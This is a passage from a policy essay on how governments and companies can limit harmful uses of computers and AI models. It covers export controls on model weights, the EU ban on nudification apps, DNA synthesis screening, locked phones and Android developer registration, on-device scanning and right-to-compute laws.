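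A ban is therefore easiest to justify before a model is published, or when many people each do a little harm. A ban on American businesses using a model that everyone else can download fits neither case. Hosting sites could do more by refusing to list models made for an illegal purpose, though this would stop only casual owners.

Testing before release avoids the problem of recall, because the developer can still change the model or withhold it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be worldwide to be effective, which would require China's agreement. The US government's new review of advanced models, however, was at first voluntary and reportedly exempted open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Tech Policy Press agrees with the letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open-weight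 models should have the same duty as others to reduce foreseeable risks.

### What export controls can reach

Export law can bind a company that holds weights on its own servers. In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control but excluded models whose weights anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, so a developer could avoid the control by publishing the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

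In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Corgea reports that the government lifted the controls after three weeks, although at first Mythos returned only for some users.

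The government needed only one letter to stop every owner, including experts, from using the hosted model. It could not have done the same to a model that people had already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

A Just Security article against blanket bans points out that controls on downloads would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse inside the exporting country. The Commerce Department's November rule, which followed the July dispute, concerned chips and rented computing power, which a government can count and withhold, unlike published files.

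### The EU ban on nudification apps

A government can also regulate the use of a model. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned "nudification" AI systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added it to the EU's AI Act after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made sexualised images of real people in large numbers around the start of 2026.

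The AI Act's prohibitions bind companies, including foreign ones, that place a system on the EU market, and organisations that use such a system in their work. They also apply to free and open-source systems. The highest fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safeguards against such images, so the aim was to make suppliers add safeguards rather than ban image generators altogether.

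The Act does not place these duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It also regulates AI systems, and treats a model on its own as only a component of one. Someone who already has a general image model and the software to run it can therefore still produce the forbidden image on a private computer, because the ban does not make the computer block it. Other laws may apply to that person. Making sexual images of children is a crime, and a 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. But punishment under these laws comes afterwards and depends on somebody discovering the image.

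The ban is still likely to matter, because most people who make such images use an app or a website. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American campaign group, counted about 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. The stores can remove the apps, search engines can stop listing the websites, and payment companies can refuse to process payments for either. A schoolboy who would have uploaded a classmate's photo to an app may not set up an image generator instead.

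Determined computer owners can often get a model elsewhere after a supplier bans it. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai stopped hosting models made to imitate real people. Users had already copied many of them, and about 5,000 appeared on Hugging Face within weeks. Supplier bans work better against things people pay for or want quickly than against files a community will store and share for free.

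### Screening orders for DNA

For some harms, the owner needs a physical material that he can't make himself. A language model or a biological design program might produce the sequence of a dangerous virus as a string of letters, but the string infects nobody. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which assemble it from a sequence that the customer submits. Many of these companies screen their orders in roughly this way:

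1. They verify who the customer is.
2. A program compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
3. If it finds a close match, a specialist examines the order and may ask the customer what it is for.
4. The company fills the order if there is a legitimate reason, and otherwise refuses it and may report it to the authorities.

DNA has four letters, so a stretch of 50 letters has 4^50, or about 10^30, possible forms. Even with a billion dangerous stretches in the database, a random stretch would exactly match one of them only about once in 10^21 tries. But real DNA isn't random, and harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so the program still raises false alarms.

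A DNA company can handle false alarms much better than a 3D printer can, because it has each customer's name, address and institution and can call them, while the printer has only the shape of the object. The company may fill a vaccine laboratory's order for part of a dangerous virus but refuse an unknown buyer who orders the same sequence.

The check works whichever computer produced the design, because the company needs the actual sequence to make the DNA. This holds whether the customer used a hosted model, a local model without safeguards or a textbook, and even if the file was encrypted on the way. The customer can't disguise the sequence the way he can disguise text, because he needs the decoded version as physical DNA.

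He might, however, order a different sequence that does the same thing. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign the proteins of known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. They made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they helped the programs' suppliers fix the weakness, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The remaining 3 per cent shows that screening has the same difficulty as any filter that must judge function from a list of examples. But an attacker who gets a design past the program doesn't know whether it works until he tests it in a laboratory.

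Screening has been largely voluntary. In 2009, leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 called for a revised policy. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. People can still avoid screening by ordering from companies that don't do it, or by making short pieces of DNA on a machine in their own laboratory, unless the manufacturer has built in a similar check.

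Screening stops casual owners and many determined ones. It also reduces the threat from an expert who publishes a tool. Anyone can copy a sequence the expert posts, but each person who wants the virus still needs to obtain the DNA and have the skill and equipment to use it.

Suppliers of other materials can make similar checks. The EU restricts private buyers' access to certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. These rules apply whether or not the buyer got the recipe from a language model. This approach works only when the harm requires a scarce, recognisable ingredient. It doesn't help against propaganda, fraud, defamation or abusive images, which require no ingredients, or against malicious software, which requires only another computer to attack.

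## What locked computers cost and who holds the keys

Since supplier controls do little about harmful software and text, a government might want people's own computers locked. But whoever can stop one program on a machine can usually also block a competitor's app, a repair tool or a newspaper. Besides the technical questions, a lock therefore raises political ones about who decides what runs, under what rules, and what an owner can do about a refusal. The answers differ a good deal among existing devices.

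| Device | Who decides which programs run | What the owner can do about a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Most PCs | The owner | Turn off secure boot or add a key |
| Android phone under the rules of September 2026 | Google, by registering developers | Install from a connected computer, or change a setting and wait a day |
| iPhone in most countries | Apple, by reviewing apps | Use a website, or build the app with Apple's developer tools if its code is public |

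### What people gain from a lock

Locked phones seem to have less malware. In Nokia's threat report for 2020, Android phones made up 26.6 per cent of the infected devices that the company detected on mobile networks, more than 15 times the iPhone's 1.7 per cent. There were roughly three Android phones in the world for every iPhone, so the infection rate per phone was perhaps five times as high on Android. The lock may not explain all of this difference, because Apple also supplied security updates for longer than the makers of many cheap Android phones did.

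Comparing apps on the same system avoids that problem. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) reports over 90 times more malware from "sideloaded" sources, meaning anywhere outside an official store, than on Google Play. In the post, Google doesn't explain how it counted. Platon Kotzias and colleagues found a smaller difference in 2021, using data from 12 million Android phones. About 3.2 per cent of apps from alternative stores were unwanted, against 0.6 per cent from Google Play. They counted aggressive advertising software as unwanted, as well as malware. Google Play still accounted for 67 per cent of installations of unwanted apps, because people got most of their apps there.

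A lock can also protect people from their own mistakes. In a common scam, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and talks her into installing an app that steals her money. She owns the phone and, at that moment, wants the protection off, so a warning she can dismiss with one tap won't help her much.

Theft protection needs a lock for a different reason. Since September 2013, iPhone owners have been able to turn on a feature that stops anyone from setting up the phone without the owner's password. In the six months after it was introduced, iPhone thefts fell by 38 per cent in San Francisco and 24 per cent in London, according to figures from New York's attorney general. A thief holds the phone just as its owner does, so Apple has to stop both of them from replacing the software that asks for the password. But only the owner knows the password, and a lock like this need not give the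 manufacturer a say over which apps the owner runs.

### Security research under anti-circumvention law

Many countries have anti-circumvention laws, which forbid breaking technical locks. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits both bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools for doing so. Nearly all software is copyrighted, so the law can apply to a lock on a tractor or a phone as well as to one on a film.

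Researchers who look for dangerous flaws often have to bypass such locks. After a music industry group invited the public to attack its new copy protection, a team led by Edward Felten, who wrote about almost-general-purpose computers, defeated most of it. In 2001, the group warned that publication could lead to legal action under the Act, and the team withdrew its paper from a conference. The team presented the work four months later, after going to court.

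The Sony rootkit is a clearer case of harm to the public. Felten and Alex Halderman knew about problems with the XCP software almost a month before Mark Russinovich revealed the rootkit. They delayed publication to consult lawyers about the Act, and in the meantime people kept putting the discs into their computers.

The law has since become less strict. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions, and since 2016 one of these has covered good-faith security research on consumer devices. Researchers have to ask for its renewal each time. The exemption covers only breaking a lock, so someone who may legally break one may still not be allowed to share the program that does it. That restriction is aimed at experts who publish the tools that defeat most locks, but it also affects repairers and other researchers.

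### Repair and competition

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued the tractor maker Deere. They alleged that only Deere's authorised dealers could get the software needed for some repairs, which let dealers charge more and left farmers waiting at harvest time. Deere denied breaking the law.

Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) counts eight states with laws meant to make repairs cheaper and easier. Oregon's law also restricts "parts pairing", in which a device's software rejects working replacement parts that the manufacturer hasn't approved. As the title suggests, these laws won't get a tractor repaired if no official makes the manufacturer comply.

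App stores give a company similar power over its rivals. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its control of Android apps, and in 2023 a jury found that Google had an illegal monopoly. *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, 2026) reports that Google has begun to distribute rival app stores through its own. In the European Union, a competition law has made Apple allow other stores on iPhones since 2024, though Apple still checks every app they offer. Competition law can therefore open a locked platform to other sellers without giving a device's owner the final decision about what runs on it.

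### Apps removed under government pressure

On the first day of Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app recommended candidates to people who wanted to vote against the ruling party. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff.

Democratic governments use this pressure too. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers. Officials said the app put the officers in danger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says Apple acted at least partly in response to government threats, and that Google quickly did the same. It argues more generally that "when you set up a gate, you invite authorities to use it".

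Removing an app from a store has more effect when the device restricts installing apps from elsewhere. Android owners in Russia could still install the voting app from a file, but iPhone owners who didn't already have it had no comparably easy way to get it. No court heard the app's users in any of these removals.

### One key for many machines

A lock also concentrates risk in the key that signs approved software. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that more than 200 computer models from five manufacturers used the same secure-boot key, and that somebody had posted its private half on a public website in 2022. The key was a supplier's sample labelled "DO NOT TRUST", but the manufacturers shipped it in their products. Anyone with the private half and administrator access to one of these computers could approve malicious code that runs before the operating system starts.

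The secure boot on these machines still helped against attackers who didn't have the key. But owners had no reason to suspect a check that appeared to be working, and each manufacturer had to issue its own fix. If every computer in a country had to have a lock, the keys would be much more valuable to steal, and a government could demand them.

### Google's registration of Android developers

Android has traditionally let people install apps from anywhere. In August 2025, Google announced that developers would have to register with it even if they never used its store. The first phase began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). Google says this phase covers only apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. But *Google's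 new Android sideloading rules are live* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a user's report that phones also block unregistered apps from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and F-Droid, a free store for open-source software.

The rule will cover all apps on certified devices worldwide in 2027, according to the timeline in Google's *Android developer verification*. Certified devices are those that come with Google's services. F-Droid puts them at over 95 per cent of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

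To register fully, a developer must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, show government identification and prove that he holds the key that signs his apps. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without identification, but can share their apps with at most 20 devices. Google's main reason for these rules is that anonymous criminals can return under a new name each time it blocks their malware.

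Owners can still install an unregistered app through what Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains the steps, which Google designed to interrupt a scam:

1. The owner turns on developer mode and confirms that nobody is coaching her.
2. She restarts the phone, which cuts off a caller or anyone watching the screen remotely.
3. She waits one day, then confirms the change with her fingerprint, face or PIN.
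4. She allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

People who connect the phone to a computer and use Android's developer tools can skip the wait.

Volunteers write many of the apps that F-Droid distributes. heise online's *F-Droid* reports that the store can neither register these apps in its own name nor force the volunteers to register, and that the store expects the rule to end the project in its present form. EFF worries that a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance would have to register with Google and trust it not to give her identity to a government. The campaign Keep Android Open points out that malware developers can register too, and that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without releasing a new version of Android.

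The one-day wait suits its purpose well, because scammers need their victims to act while frightened. The case for collecting developers' identification is weaker. Google could have required a one-day wait before anyone first installed an app from outside a store, whoever wrote the app. This would have protected the same victims without a register of developers, though it would have delayed people who wanted a well-known company's app and would not have helped Google exclude repeat offenders.

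F-Droid's prediction may be too pessimistic, because its most committed users will wait a day. But an app store also needs new users, and many casual owners will give up.

Registration identifies an app's author but does not check what the app produces, so a registered app that runs a downloaded language model can still write any text the model is capable of. But if Google or a government later decided to block such apps, most of the system needed to do it would already exist, and Google could remove the owner's ability to bypass it.

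### Scanning on the owner's own phone

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to search for known images of child sexual abuse on people's iPhones. Such images circulate for years, and a company can't search for them on its servers if its customers' files are encrypted with keys it doesn't have. The check would have applied only to photos on their way to iCloud, Apple's storage service:

1. The phone turns each photo into a short number.
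2. It compares this number with a list made from known abuse images. Encryption hides both the list and the result from the owner.
3. It attaches the encrypted result to the photo and uploads both.
4. Once an account has about 30 matches, Apple can read those results. An employee looks at the matching pictures and reports the account if they show abuse.

The short number is a perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes to a picture. In a simplified version, the phone shrinks the picture to four grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. If the squares have brightness 200, 50, 180 and 90, the average is 130 and the hash is 1010. Brightening the whole picture by 10 raises the average to 140 but doesn't change the hash. Apple's version used a neural network and produced 96 bits.

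Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the hashing program from iPhones and made unrelated pictures with matching hashes. Apple planned a second check on its servers to catch such false matches. Security researchers objected more strongly that the system could be used to search for other material.

Making the scanner detect other kinds of images would require only a new list. If the list contains 1010, the hash of an abuse image, and somebody adds 0110, the hash of a protest poster, the same program will also detect photos of the poster. The phone's owner can't see the addition because the list is encrypted. Apple promised to use only hashes supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries, and to give every iPhone the same list. These were sensible precautions, and Apple's employees would have noticed if the matches were posters. But these safeguards depended on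 Apple's conduct, and a government could pass a law that required a different list or sent the matches straight to the police.

A scanner for new images or for text would use a trained classifier instead of a list. Giving it a new target would require retraining the classifier and sending out new weights. That is more work than changing a list, but it still only replaces a data file.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, defended that decision, writing that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

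The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that could have forced messaging companies to detect abuse material even in encrypted conversations. Encrypted messages are readable only on the sender's and receiver's devices, so in practice the scanning would have had to happen there. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory detection, under which companies could keep scanning voluntarily and the Commission would be asked to reconsider the matter within three years. Parliament and the governments must both approve the final law, and neither position includes the Commission's original requirement.

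Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require services to use approved technology to find abuse material, including in private messages. The government told Parliament that Ofcom would do so only when it was technically feasible, and in December 2024 Ofcom consulted on how accurate the technology must be. In the winter of 2025–26, Lord Nash, a former education minister, proposed an amendment to a children's bill in the House of Lords. It would require phones and tablets to have tamper-proof software to stop people from recording, sending or viewing abuse images.

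Nash's proposal would require more control over the device than Apple's plan. Apple's customers could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud photo storage. To stop an owner from viewing a file in any app, software has to control the screen and resist removal, which requires the fully locked computer described earlier.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Some American legislators want to limit what governments can demand of computer owners. Montana passed the first such law in April 2025. Its sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, told Pluribus News that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation".

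The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. If such an action infringes the rights to property and free expression, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A compelling interest is one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government can't achieve in a less restrictive way. Examples in the Act include fighting fraud and protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes.

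A Montana town that banned local language models would therefore have to show that nothing milder would work. A state rule like New York's on 3D printers would probably face the same test, since a printer contains hardware and software that process data. The Act would still let the town or the state punish someone who used a computer to commit a crime.

The law does not affect most of the locks described above, because it binds only Montana's state and local governments. Apple and Google may still refuse apps, and federal law and copyright law still apply, including the ban on circumvention. The law is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or add exceptions.

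New Hampshire legislators considered a similar bill in 2026 but sent it for further study, and it did not become law, as Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that such laws rightly move the burden of proof from citizens to the government and direct it towards illegal conduct instead of the tool. ALEC drafts model bills for state legislators, and Gizmodo notes that Montana's law is nearly identical to one of them. Critics told Gizmodo that these laws might mainly help large companies resist regulation of their AI projects. The wording allows this because it protects data centre owners as well as laptop owners.

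### If one program could kill millions

Doctorow argued that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except one. The strongest reply is that he is right, but people may have to give up some general-purpose computing anyway. If a program on a home computer could help one person kill millions, a locked platform might be the lesser evil. In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about technology in general. He imagined a civilisation in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from household materials, and argued that it would need far more surveillance and control to survive.

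In principle, a large enough risk could justify locking computers. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses a local program to cause 10 million deaths. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, and a lock that removed a tenth of that risk would save 1,000. Few people would put their right to install any app above that. But a government that wants to lock a billion computers needs evidence for its own estimates of the risk and of how much a lock would reduce it.

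It would first have to show that the program really lets people do more than they can with books, websites and the help they can already get. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested this by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that stood in for making a virus. Half could use language models and half could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit was possible. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so this is weak evidence about them, but the same kind of trial could supply better evidence without waiting for a disaster.

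The government would also need to estimate how much of the danger a lock would remove. The danger comes from the few owners who are willing and able to kill on that scale, and they could keep an old PC offline. Trials should therefore pay skilled outsiders to try to defeat the lock, using any older equipment they like.

A government should also compare the lock with narrower measures. To keep someone from making a virus, it could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would not restrict computers. The case for locking computers is stronger when an attack needs only software. Even then, money spent on fixing security flaws in hospitals' and power companies' systems might save more lives than locking would, and it would also protect those systems from attackers whose computers were never locked.

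The government has to weigh any benefit against the danger from whoever holds the keys, or from whoever writes the rules if the hardware runs only code proved to follow them. A stolen key or an authoritarian government could affect every computer at once.

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes what people could lose. Gladstein works at the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. If a dissident plans a protest with a company's hosted model, the authorities might obtain her questions. A model on her own laptop keeps them private. A sealed local model might also keep them private, but she would have to trust whoever sealed it, and a computer that ran only approved models would let her government choose them.
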